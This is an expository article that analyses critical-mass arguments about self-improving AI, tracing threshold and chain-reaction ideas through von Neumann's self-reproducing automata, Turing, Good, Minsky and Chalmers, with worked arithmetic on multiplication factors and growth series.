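# Critical-mass arguments about self-improving AI

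## What critical-mass arguments about self-improving AI claim

A critical-mass argument about artificial intelligence (AI) holds that a program's improvements to itself die out below some level and compound above it, much like a nuclear reaction in uranium. In a small lump of uranium, most of the neutrons from splitting atoms escape. In a large enough lump, they split further atoms, which release more neutrons, and a chain reaction starts. Grace (2015) describes the AI version in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*: as people add intelligence to a pile of intelligence, perhaps little happens until the pile reaches a critical level, and then a chain of improvements starts that outruns the people who assembled it. Versions of the idea go back to the late 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine more complicated than itself.

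The critical-mass claim is about a threshold, and it is separate from the claim that AI will become very capable. Human researchers could take AI far past human ability through steady work, without a chain reaction. A chain reaction could also start but run out of things to improve while AI is still only modestly capable. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) illustrates the first possibility with a mathematical model. In one scenario, AI helps with AI research but never enough for the gains to compound, and it still reaches superintelligence after about 74 years, compared with 96 years without that help. Burtsev chose the model's settings for illustration, so the exact times mean little, but the scenario is coherent.

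Grace separates the claim that there is a threshold from the claim that progress across the whole field will be abrupt. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as strong as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as strong. That jump came from the move from chemical to nuclear reactions, and almost none of it is explained by the all-or-nothing behaviour of a single lump of uranium. So a critical mass in one AI system, even if it exists, is weak evidence that the technology as a whole will arrive suddenly.

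### The basic terms

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or its successors, and the improved system continues the work. METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI systems, notes that some people apply the term to any feedback from AI models to the making of better models, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for a process that needs no people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says that no system has done this yet. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses it much more broadly, including cases in which people still do almost all the work and cases in which the gains soon die out. The broad sense is better for thinking about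 thresholds, because a definition that includes runaway growth assumes what a critical-mass argument has to show.

A seed AI is an initial AI built to improve itself by understanding and rewriting its own design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, coined the term. According to LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of this debate, a seed AI may begin with minimal intelligence and reach human level or beyond by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. Recursive self-improvement doesn't require a seed AI. It also happens when a company uses its current models to help train next year's models, even though no program edits itself.

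Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* describes a soft takeoff as one that lasts years or decades; a hard takeoff is very fast.

In many critical-mass arguments, the quantity that has to reach the critical level is generality, the range of problems a system can handle, including the problem of improving AI. A chess program can keep getting better at chess without getting better at writing chess programs. AI research draws on skill in programming, mathematics, choosing experiments and judging which results to trust. A system that lacks one of these skills may stall there, even if it is strong in the others.

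It is much less clear that generality has to be high. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, allows that a specialised programming AI with less general intelligence than a mouse might significantly improve itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that AI could advance quickly in the narrow skills of AI research while the broader abilities that matter to the rest of the economy lag behind. Generality is also hard to measure. Forethought's paper notes that researchers disagree about whether intelligence means the ability to do many things or the ability to learn many things from little input. "A critical level of generality" therefore has no definite meaning until someone picks a scale.

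### Three things called "the threshold"

A capability threshold is the minimum level of ability a system needs to make a useful improvement to itself. For example, a child passes one when they can read well enough to use a dictionary, because they can then look up unknown words and become a better reader without asking an adult.

Writers disagree widely about where the important capability threshold lies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* reports that some analysts see a critical threshold in systems that could handle the entire cycle of AI development, from framing research questions to testing the new system. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky expects a jump when an AI understands the theory of AI well enough to rewrite a textbook on it. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the computer scientist Toby Walsh considers it anthropocentric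 to place the critical point near human level. Yudkowsky concedes much of this in a later paper. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or theory, which suggests that a machine could start well below human level, provided it searched efficiently and put each gain straight back into the search.

A gain threshold is the point at which each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of equal worth. Rumours have a similar threshold. A rumour spreads if each person who hears it passes it on to more than one new person, on average, and dies out if the average is less than one. If each improvement leads to two others that are each a third as valuable, the process is below the threshold even though the number of improvements grows.

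A universality threshold is the point at which a system can in principle construct or learn anything in a whole class, given time and resources. A home computer has passed such a threshold because it can run any program, given enough time and memory, while a pocket calculator can do only the sums its maker built in. Von Neumann's constructor, a machine that builds other machines from coded descriptions, has also passed one. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) apply von Neumann's idea to the models behind chatbots. They propose an "introspection threshold", which a system passes when it can form and use a sufficiently complete description of the part of itself it is trying to improve.

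A system can pass one of these thresholds without passing the others. The home computer is universal, and it could run a better version of its own operating system, but it will never write one. It has passed neither the capability threshold nor the gain threshold. Zhang and colleagues prove a formal counterpart. A program of the kind they construct has complete power to modify itself, but no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement, which limits how useful that power is.

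The child with the dictionary has passed the capability threshold, but probably not the gain threshold, since each entry clears up only one word and the useful entries run out. AI laboratories may have been in a similar position in September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each extra point on an index of AI capability had been raising research productivity by about 9%, and that a self-sustaining acceleration would need 15%. They add that the 9% figure has been rising. Yudkowsky's programmer with less than the mind of a mouse would pass the gain threshold if it could keep finding improvements, but it would still be very bad at nearly everything else and far short of universality.

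A system cannot pass the gain threshold by its own efforts unless it has passed the capability threshold, because a chain of improvements needs a first one. But passing the capability threshold does not guarantee passing the gain threshold. The British statistician I. J. Good inferred that it did in 1965, when he wrote that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not follow if new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, or if the loop has to wait for something else, such as computing power.

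### The arithmetic of a chain

The multiplication factor, written *k*, is the average number of further improvements that each improvement produces. Yudkowsky took it from reactor physics, where it counts neutrons. He said that he intended no argument by analogy, and the arithmetic does not depend on one.

Suppose that one improvement leads to *k* further improvements. Each of those leads to *k* more, which makes *k*² in the next round, then *k*³, and so on. The total, counting the original, is

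1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + ...

When *k* is below 1, the series 1 + *k* + *k*² + … has a finite total, *S*. Multiplying every term by *k* gives the same series without its leading 1, so *kS* = *S* − 1 and *S* = 1/(1 − *k*). Counting the original improvement, the total is 2 improvements when *k* is 0.5, 10 when *k* is 0.9, and 100 when *k* is 0.99. Raising *k* from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the total by ten, even though that increase is less than a quarter of the size of the increase from 0.5 to 0.9. When *k* is 1 or more, the series has no finite total.

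The next table compares a chain just below the gain threshold with one just above it, counting the original improvement as the first round.

| Rounds | Total with *k* = 0.99 | Total with *k* = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 10.5 |
| 100 | about 63 | about 170 |
| 1,000 | about 100 | about 2.1 million |

A smooth change in *k* can produce an abrupt change in outcome without any sudden change inside the system. If a research team raises *k* by a hundredth every few months, the step from 0.99 to 1.00 will look to them like any other, but it turns a process that stops into one that has no limit of its own. This purely arithmetical point is the strongest one in favour of critical-mass arguments.

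In the top row of the table, the two totals differ by less than a tenth after ten rounds. Nobody measures the value of AI improvements that finely, so the change would be hard to see coming. Burtsev reaches the same conclusion from a more elaborate model, in which a system that has only just crossed the threshold is hard to tell from one that is speeding up for ordinary reasons, and a system well below it can be making fast progress because people are spending heavily on it. Forethought's paper goes further, arguing that observations over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one already knows the shape of the curve, because tiny differences near the threshold decide the outcome and the available measurements are rough. Such observations still count as some evidence.

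The series leaves out how long each round takes and when improvements run out, both of which matter a great deal for takeoff. Forethought's paper uses the term "generation time" for the length of one round of the loop in which one AI system helps to make the next. With *k* at 1.01, the number of new improvements per round doubles about every 70 rounds. That takes 35 years if a round lasts six months, which is too slow to be called a hard takeoff, but only 70 minutes if a round lasts one minute. Real loops differ by at least that much. According to the paper, developing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades and finding a better method for the main training run takes months, whereas changing the scaffold, the ordinary program around a language model that prompts it and runs its code, can take seconds. The quickest loops are also likely to run out of improvements soonest,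 according to the paper, because they affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

The series also assumes that *k* stays fixed, which is unlikely in any real process. Each improvement changes the system that looks for the next one and leaves one fewer to find. In Burtsev's model, a system can cross the threshold, compound for a while, and drop back below it as the remaining problems get harder. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect that even faster-than-exponential growth would in practice bend into an S-shaped curve, and say that nobody knows where the bend would come. "Runs away" therefore has to mean "runs a long way before something stops it", and how far it goes is a separate question from whether *k* ever exceeded 1.

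### Four questions for any case

People have made critical-mass arguments about machines as different as a self-copying automaton and a company full of language models. These arguments can be compared by asking the same four questions about each.

- **What quantity has to pass the threshold?** It might be the number of parts in a machine, the stock of facts in a database, the range of problems a program can handle, or *k* itself. An argument that names no quantity gives nobody anything to measure.
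- **What happens below it?** The gains may shrink to nothing, or level off, or the system may get worse from one generation to the next. Only some of these fit the series above.
- **What happens above it?** "More than one further improvement" is compatible with slow growth for decades, and with a burst that ends early. A universal machine may simply sit there.
- **Who or what supplies the improvements?** Suppose that *k* is 0.9 and that human programmers add one improvement of their own in every round. Output then climbs towards ten improvements a round and levels off, and while it is climbing it looks a good deal like self-improvement. Take the programmers away and it shrinks by a tenth each round. The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system: in Burtsev's model several laboratories can each sit below the threshold while the group of them, borrowing from one another,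 sits above it.

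## Von Neumann's machine that builds more complicated machines

In von Neumann's argument about machines that build other machines, the quantity that has to pass a threshold is what he called "complication". *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in Pasadena on 20 September 1948 and published in 1951, sets out a puzzle about such machines. A machine that can build another must in some way contain a complete description of it, along with whatever it takes to read the description and carry it out. The builder therefore ought to be more complicated than the thing it builds, as a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. A line of machines that build machines should then get simpler with each generation, until it reaches one that can build nothing.

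Living things do not follow this rule. Kittens grow up to be as complicated as their parents, and over long stretches of evolution descendants have become more complicated than their ancestors. In five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, published as the first part of *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), von Neumann pointed out that today's organisms descend from ones so much simpler that the earlier organism could not conceivably have held a description of the later one. He remarked that anyone can get into a frame of mind in which the rule seems obvious, or into one in which its negation does.

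### The minimum level and the "critical size"

In his Hixon Symposium lecture in Pasadena, von Neumann said that complication is "probably degenerative" at its lower levels, meaning that every machine that can build others can build only less complicated ones. This stops being true of every machine at "a certain minimum level", beyond which complication "can become self-supporting and even increasing".

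In the Illinois lectures, von Neumann spoke of a "critical size" below which the building of machines by machines degenerates. Above that size, the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", meaning that each machine produces others that are more complex and more capable than itself.

The Illinois wording is more striking than the Hixon wording but less reliable. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures after von Neumann's death, worked from a typescript of a tape recording that had turned out badly, with gaps, missing words and passages that made no sense. The recording no longer exists. Burks kept von Neumann's phrasing where he could, but he warned readers that much of the text is heavily edited. The Hixon text is a lightly edited version of what von Neumann read out, and its threshold passage doesn't mention an explosion. In both versions, von Neumann says only what *can* happen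 above the threshold.

Von Neumann admitted that he did not know how to measure complication, a notion he called "vague, unscientific, and imperfect". He said he meant what a thing can do, not how intricate it is. A heap of a million girders has many parts but almost no complication in this sense. He hoped that studying examples would lead to a proper definition, as long work on simple systems had led physicists to the concepts of energy and entropy. In the meantime he used what he called the crudest possible standard, the number of parts.

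Von Neumann guessed that if a machine were made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, the minimum number of parts it would need to build more complicated machines would be "in the millions". He added that he had no good estimate, that getting one would be laborious, and that the answer would depend on how one defined the parts. By his count, the computing machines of 1948 had thousands or tens of thousands of elements, far fewer than this minimum. He never published a calculation to support the figure.

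### A machine that works from descriptions

Von Neumann needed an example of a machine above the threshold. He imagined a large container with an unlimited supply of simple parts floating in it. The machine floats among them, catches the parts it needs, and joins them together. The choice of parts matters. He said that if each part could already do what a living organism does, there would be no problem left to solve, and if the parts were single atoms, questions of chemistry would obscure the problem.

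About a dozen kinds of part are enough. Burks reconstructed a list of eight from the notes and memories of people who heard von Neumann lecture privately in June 1948. Four of them handle signals. The others are a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts when it gets a signal, a part that welds and a part that cuts. The machine identifies each part it catches by touching it with two probes. For example, a girder does not carry a signal, and a muscle contracts.

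Von Neumann took the plan of the machine from the mathematician Alan Turing, who had shown in the 1930s that a single computing machine can do the work of any other if it is given a description of that machine. Turing's machine writes marks on a tape, and von Neumann wanted one that would produce other machines in the same general way. The machine he described in the Hixon lecture has three components.

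- **A is the constructor.** Give it the description of any machine, and it builds that machine from the floating parts. The description is itself a chain of parts, with marks along it like the holes in a punched tape.
- **B is the copier.** Give it a description, and it makes a second chain with the same marks. It does not act on what the marks mean.
- **C is the control.** It first sets A to work on the description. When A has finished, C has B copy the description, puts the copy inside the new machine, and cuts the new machine loose.

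A can build machines larger than itself, which is not mysterious, because someone has to supply the longer description that a larger machine needs. B only copies what it is given. Von Neumann pointed out that someone who fully understood A and B could still believe that complication always declines, since on any reasonable view a machine's description is as complicated as the machine.

Von Neumann used the letter D for A, B and C joined together. The decisive step is to give D a description of itself. A then builds a second D, B copies the description, and C puts the copy inside the second D and releases it. The second machine is no simpler than the first, and it can do the same again.

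(In the Illinois lectures he gave the letter D to the extra component that he had called F in Pasadena. The lettering here is that of the Hixon lecture.)

### Why the description does not have to describe itself

Without B, this design would lead to an infinite regress. The offspring needs its own description to reproduce. If A had to build that description the way it builds everything else, the parent's description would have to cover both the machine and the description, then the longer description that results, and so on without end.

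Von Neumann put numbers on the difficulty in a manuscript of 1952–53, which forms the second part of the 1966 book. There he replaced the floating parts with a flat grid of squares, an idea he owed to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Each square is always in one of 29 states, and a machine is a pattern of states. Take a machine that fits into a rectangle α squares wide and β squares high. To describe it, one gives a number for the state of each square and six more numbers for the size and position of the rectangle. That makes αβ + 6 numbers, with αβ + 5 commas between them and a full stop at the end. If each number takes up only one square, the description needs

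(αβ + 6) + (αβ + 5) + 1 = 2αβ + 12 squares.

A machine of 100 by 100 squares covers 10,000 squares, but its description covers at least 20,012, so the description cannot fit inside the machine. Enlarging the machine to make room also makes the description longer.

The copier avoids this problem because it copies a description mark by mark, so it doesn't need to be bigger to copy a longer one. The description needs to cover only A, B and C, not itself, and the offspring still receives a copy of it. Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, describes this as using the same information in two ways, with the machine both interpreting it as instructions and copying it as uninterpreted data.

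Living cells do both of these things with DNA, copying it for their offspring and reading it to make proteins. McMullin and Hasegawa note in *Von Neumann Redux* that biologists worked out the structure of DNA only in 1953, and the machinery that reads it only around 1960. Von Neumann had arrived at the same division of labour by logic alone, which is good evidence that he had found something real about how organisms reproduce. He also thought the comparison was limited, because a gene probably holds only a few general cues and not a complete plan of the organism.

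Von Neumann had the machine copy itself from a description, instead of inspecting its own body, because he thought inspection could disturb it. Finding out the state of a live machine means sending signals into it, and those signals could trigger it to act, whereas a description doesn't change when it is read. He also suspected that a machine that worked out its own description from scratch would run into logical paradoxes. The first problem doesn't arise for a program stored in computer memory, because one part of the program can read the stored code without disturbing it. Many self-copying programs work this way.

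### Adding a part that the parent did not have

So far the offspring is as complicated as its parent and no more. To get more, von Neumann added a further component, F, which can be any machine at all. Take a plain D, with no F, and put into it a description of D and F together. A builds everything the description calls for, B copies the description, and C puts the two together:

D with a description of (D + F) → (D + F) with a description of (D + F).

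The offspring has a part, F, that its parent lacked. It can still reproduce because it contains working versions of A, B and C, and its own offspring will also have F. If complication is the number of parts in the working machine, the parent has built something more complicated than itself, so the rule that started the puzzle is false.

Von Neumann's own remark about descriptions raises a problem. If a description of F is as complicated as F, then the parent already had all of F's complication in coded form. By this count, A adds no complication when it builds F. The increase came earlier, when somebody replaced the description of D with the longer description of D and F. The argument therefore depends largely on what happens when descriptions change.

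By a mutation von Neumann meant a random change to one element anywhere in the system. The outcome depends on where it falls.

| Where the change falls | What usually follows |
|---|---|
| A, B or C in the machine itself | The machine fails to reproduce itself completely |
| The part of the description for A, B or C | The machine has offspring, but they are sterile |
| The part of the description for F | The offspring have a different F, and so do their descendants |

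If C is damaged, for instance, it may no longer switch on A and B at the right moment. Von Neumann said that most random changes are lethal, but a change to the description of F need not be, because A, B and C do not depend on F and they build and copy whatever the description contains. A change to F in the machine itself would not be inherited, because A builds the offspring from the description.

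*From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, slightly overstates von Neumann's result when it credits him with showing how complexity can increase through inherited mutations. In both lectures the mutation turns F into a different component, F′, but he does not say that F′ is more complicated than F. A copying error could lengthen the description by repeating part of it, but he did not work through that case. He demonstrated inherited variation, and a machine that will faithfully build and pass on something more complicated if a description of it arises.

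### McMullin's reading

Many accounts treat the design as a proof that a machine can reproduce itself. In his 2011 talk *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, which draws on a paper he published in 2000, Barry McMullin calls this "Burks' problem". According to McMullin, von Neumann's real problem was how machines can build machines more complicated than themselves in a general and open-ended way. A solution has to be a family of machines that spans a wide range of complexity, with steps of construction and mutation connecting all its members. McMullin asks "for good measure" that every member also be able to reproduce, because reproduction is necessary for Darwinian selection, though not sufficient.

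The extra component F supplies such a family. It has one member for each possible F, and it has no upper limit because there is no largest F. Changing the description of F leads from one member to another. A, B and C stay the same, so every machine along the way can reproduce, even if its F is a useless jumble, provided the jumble doesn't interfere with the other components. The physicist Freeman Dyson drew the same lesson in 1979, in a passage that *From Idea to Reality* quotes. He said that as organisms become more complex, evolution only has to modify and extend the genetic instructions, and doesn't have to redesign the basic machinery of life.

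McMullin's reading fits the Illinois lectures well. Von Neumann presented the design there as an answer to the puzzle about complication, and he said that what happens in nature is "one degree better than self-reproduction", since organisms have become more elaborate over time. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, also interprets him as seeking the minimum complexity at which evolution by natural selection becomes possible. The reading fits the Hixon lecture less well, because when von Neumann stated his problem exactly there, he asked whether an assembly of parts could build others exactly like itself. His manuscript of 1952–53 lists self-reproduction and evolution as separate questions. He promised a definite yes to the question about self-reproduction, but said that the one about evolution first needed a clearer formulation. So McMullin is probably right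 about von Neumann's aim, but most of the detailed work was on reproduction.

### How much of the threshold the design establishes

Von Neumann's design is strong evidence for one half of the threshold claim, that above some level machines can build others as complicated as themselves or more so. He died before completing the version on the grid, and Burks finished it from the manuscript. *From Idea to Reality* cites a 1955 estimate that one machine and its description take up about 200,000 squares. The first version to run on a computer, in 1995, involved some simplifications.

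The other half of the claim is that every machine below that level can build only simpler ones. Von Neumann offered no proof of this. He said in the manuscript that he could show that certain machines were possible, but not that his constructions were the best available or that his assumptions were the fewest possible. A working machine of 200,000 squares is not evidence that one of 2,000 squares would fail. The 200,000 figure also does not test his earlier guess of millions of parts, because a square with 29 possible states is a different sort of part from a girder or a muscle.

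Taken literally, this half of the claim is false, because some simple things copy themselves. A growing crystal produces more crystal that is no less complicated. Von Neumann knew this, so he also required a self-reproducing machine to be able to pass on mutations. But in Avida, a simulated world in which programs compete for space in computer memory, a program of 15 instructions can copy itself, and according to McMullin and Hasegawa such programs also pass on their mutations. According to McMullin, Burks proposed a different test in 1970, which required the machine to work as a computer as well as reproduce. In 1973 Gabor Herman met an even stricter version of this test with a grid whose cells spread like a crystal while also containing the working head of a universal computer. His cells were simpler than von Neumann's, and the reproduction was still trivial. Herman concluded that being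 a self-reproducing universal computer and constructor is not in itself relevant to the problem.

Langton suggested another test, that the machine must both interpret its description and copy it. He then built a small loop of cells that passes the test but can build only more loops. McMullin regards the loop as trivial too, though his question mark after the word "clearly" suggests some doubt. All these examples can copy themselves, but none has von Neumann's constructor A, which can build any machine in a very large class if given the right description. If von Neumann's threshold has a definite location, it is the point where a machine gains such a constructor, which makes it a universality threshold.

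### Where F comes from, whether it is any use, and how fast things happen

Nothing in the design invents F, so its description must come from a designer or a random change. Von Neumann mentioned another possibility in a short passage on evolution in the 1952–53 manuscript. The machine could include a device that alters the machine's description, including the part for F, according to what has happened to the machine during its life. Its offspring would then inherit the results of its experience. This is the closest he came to what people now call recursive self-improvement. He thought it was a step in the right direction but said that it would need "very considerable additional analyses", which he never carried out.

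The design also doesn't test whether F is useful. A will build a component that does nothing as readily as one that does something difficult, but only the second makes the machine more complicated in von Neumann's preferred sense. In nature, selection provides this test. Von Neumann noted that his machines would conflict when they spread into one another's space, and that this might produce selection among them, under conditions that "may be quite complicated". He left out fuel and repair, and didn't try to explain how the first such machine could arise.

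Selection does not always favour machines above the threshold. McMullin and Hasegawa wrote a program for Avida on von Neumann's plan. It had a description and a table for translating the description into working instructions, and the description also encoded the table. They expected the table to stay the same or evolve slowly. Instead, in every early run, the programs degenerated quite quickly into plain self-copiers with no separate description. A single mutation was enough to start this. The self-copiers then took over because they avoided the work of translation without losing anything, and the change was practically irreversible. McMullin and Hasegawa point out that Avida makes self-copying unusually easy, and they planned to change the conditions to give programs with descriptions an advantage. The runs show that passing von Neumann's threshold does not guarantee that machines will stay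 above it or become more complicated, though they do not show that his kind of machine always decays.

Von Neumann's general design does not determine how fast the number of machines grows. In the Illinois version, A, the universal constructor, uses up a description as it builds. B, the copier, makes two copies. A consumes one and the other goes to the offspring, so the parent has none left and can never build again. Each round therefore starts and ends with one machine that can reproduce. Burks observed in a note to the lectures that if B made three copies, the parent could keep one. The number of machines that can reproduce would then double every round, reaching about a thousand after ten. In chain-reaction terms, the multiplication factor is 1 with two copies and 2 with three, although both versions have the same universal constructor.

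A growing number of machines does not mean growing complication either. Suppose someone adds one small component to the description in every generation. Each machine is then more complicated than its parent, which is what von Neumann meant by "explosive", but the growth is steady: after a thousand generations, the machine has only a thousand extra components. For the growth to compound, each added component F would have to make the next one easier to find. Neither lecture describes a mechanism for this, though later writers have cited the threshold passages in support of an AI takeoff.

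## Turing's atomic pile and Good's ultraintelligent machine

Two years after von Neumann's Pasadena lecture, Alan Turing compared minds to lumps of uranium. In his version, ideas are what multiply. The comparison comes near the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he also proposed testing a machine by seeing whether a questioner could tell it from a person in a typed conversation.

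Turing was answering an objection that goes back to Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Critics of machine intelligence tend to say that a machine can do *only* that, but Turing pointed out that the word "only" isn't in her sentence. He had already offered some quick replies, such as that his own machines often surprised him and that a person's original work may just grow from a seed that a teacher planted.

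In the critics' view, a machine given an idea responds a little and then falls silent, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing also compared such a machine to an atomic pile (then the name for a nuclear reactor) below critical size, in which a neutron entering from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance will very likely keep growing until it destroys the pile.

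Turing thought that most human minds are "sub-critical", meaning that an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A "smallish proportion" are super-critical, and in these an idea may lead to a whole theory of secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas. Animals' minds seemed to him very definitely sub-critical. He then asked whether a machine could be made super-critical. If it could, Lovelace's objection would lose most of its force, because people might still supply the first idea, but the machine's output would have no fixed relation to it.

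Turing left the question open. He wrote that he did not present the passage as a convincing argument, and called it a recitation "tending to produce belief". He did not count anyone's ideas, and he thought the only satisfactory support for his views would come from trying the conversation test at the end of the century.

The passage is also not about self-improvement. A mathematician who turns a hint into a theory has more ideas afterwards but much the same brain, and at some point the theory is finished. Turing also put most people below his threshold, so it doesn't lie at human level. A few pages earlier he described a machine that observes the results of its own behaviour and modifies its own programs to achieve some purpose more effectively, and he expected such machines in the near future. But he never connected these machines to the threshold, or suggested that one such modification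 would lead to more than one other.

Turing's proposal for a "child machine" bears on how capable a self-improving machine has to be at the start. He estimated that writing the program for an adult mind would take about sixty people fifty years, so he suggested writing a program for a child's mind and educating it. He hoped that a child's brain contains very little mechanism, but he set no minimum for the program. He considered both making it as simple as possible and building in a complete system of logic. Either way, people supply most of the improvement. Teachers give the lessons, and an experimenter tries one child machine after another and judges which learns better.

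### Good's argument

I. J. Good, who had been a codebreaker with Turing during the war, applied the idea of a threshold to the design of machines. In 1951 he reviewed a book by Douglas Hartree that Turing had cited on Lovelace's objection. Good wrote that a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to his superior "if the machine could do its own programming".

A fuller version appears on the last page of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a report Good wrote for IBM. He argued that once people had a machine that was "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would then "clearly occur", and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He thought this could lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race.

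Good also used the phrase "critical size", as von Neumann had in his Illinois lectures, which were still unpublished. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near that size, so he expected the world to pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. He was wrong about usefulness, since people found plenty of uses for translation programs and chatbots well before any machine could outdo them at designing machines. This particular reason for expecting a short transition therefore no longer holds.

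The famous version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It takes up only a few lines, and it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design "even better machines".
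4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first step is a definition, and few people would dispute the second. The third is ambiguous, because Good doesn't say what the new machines would be better than. If he means better than the machines people can design, the step follows directly. If he means better than the ultraintelligent machine itself, the step also requires the assumption that people designed that machine. Since the machine can design better machines than people can, it could then design one better than itself.

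The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. They imply that a better machine is possible, and perhaps a better one after that, but they don't establish how much better each would be or how long it would take to design. Good came closest to addressing this in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that if anyone could build such a machine, then a machine that cost twice as much could, fairly probably, be ultraintelligent. That would make it remarkably easy to get from ordinary intelligence to ultraintelligence, but he gave no basis for the figure.

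The threshold in Good's argument is the ability to design machines better than people can. His definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires much more than this. The argument would work just as well for a machine that was superb at designing machines but very bad at chess and poetry.

Good wrote that people could stop inventing after the first ultraintelligent machine only if it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. People who quote him sometimes leave out this condition. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000.

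### Minsky's two requirements

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described a different threshold in September 1966, in an article that *Scientific American* later excerpted as *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. He wrote that to improve itself substantially, a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. The programs of 1966 were "not quite smart enough" and could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Von Neumann had said much the same about machines at the lower levels of complication. Once people had devised programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement, Minsky expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin. He found it hard to say how close this threshold was, but wrote that once it is crossed "the world will not be the same",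 a sentence that Yampolskiy (2015) quotes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*.

Minsky's account improves on Good's in one respect, because it names abilities that someone could test for, and neither has to be at human level. But his is still a capability threshold, and he moves from it to a rapid process as quickly as Good does. In Yampolskiy's example of what could go wrong, a program that makes other programs run faster is applied to its own code. With illustrative figures, the first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain. The program would stop at about a quarter faster than it began, even though it can work on itself and can recognise an improvement, which only requires comparing running times. One may doubt, though, that it understands its own workings in Minsky's sense.

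### Chalmers's proportionality premise

The philosopher David Chalmers filled the gap in Good's argument with an explicit premise. In *The Singularity* (2010), he imagines a series of machines in which the first is more intelligent than any human and each designs the next. If every machine exceeds its designer's intelligence by at least some fixed ratio, the series must eventually reach what he calls superintelligence, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers sets aside wars, loss of interest and deliberate prevention, which would stop a system from using an ability it has. This exclusion does not cover a shortage of possible improvements, because the system would then lack the ability.

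The step from each machine to the next depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument and thinks that denying it is perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. When he replied to 26 commentaries on the paper in 2012, he was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on the thesis.

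Chalmers illustrates how the thesis might fail with a series in which a 10% increase in intelligence leads to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares this series with one that gains a steady 10% each generation and one that gains 10% divided by the generation number. Each figure is a multiple of the first machine's intelligence.

| Generations | 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … |
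|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 100 | about 13,800 | 1.21 | 1.67 |

With a steady 10% gain, the series passes 100 times its starting level at the 49th generation and has no upper limit. If the gain halves each generation, the product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … never exceeds about 1.21. The third series also has no upper limit, but it takes about 620 generations to double, which is too slow to call an explosion.

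The halving series shows why Good's threshold is not enough. A machine that far surpasses people at everything, as his definition requires, designs a machine 10% better than itself, which designs one 5% better again, with the gain halving each time. Every machine in the series is better than people at designing machines, and each designs a better one, so Good's first three steps hold throughout. Yet the series levels off about 21% above the first machine, which had already left people far behind.

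These percentages mean nothing without a scale for intelligence. Chalmers admits that if his argument works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on another, such as a logarithmic one. Scores of 100, 110 and 121 rise by 10% at each step, but their logarithms, 2, 2.041 and 2.083, rise by about 2%, and the percentage shrinks slightly at each step. Chalmers asks for a scale that agrees reasonably well with ordinary judgements of intelligence.

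Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". It relies on an ability, perhaps programming, for which having more of it brings a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems that have it. As this ability grows from one system to the next, so will the abilities people care about, such as scientific reasoning, if they are correlated with it. This version does not require a high level of generality, and Chalmers allows that the process could in principle begin with a system far below human intelligence, though he thinks it is not obvious that such systems exist.

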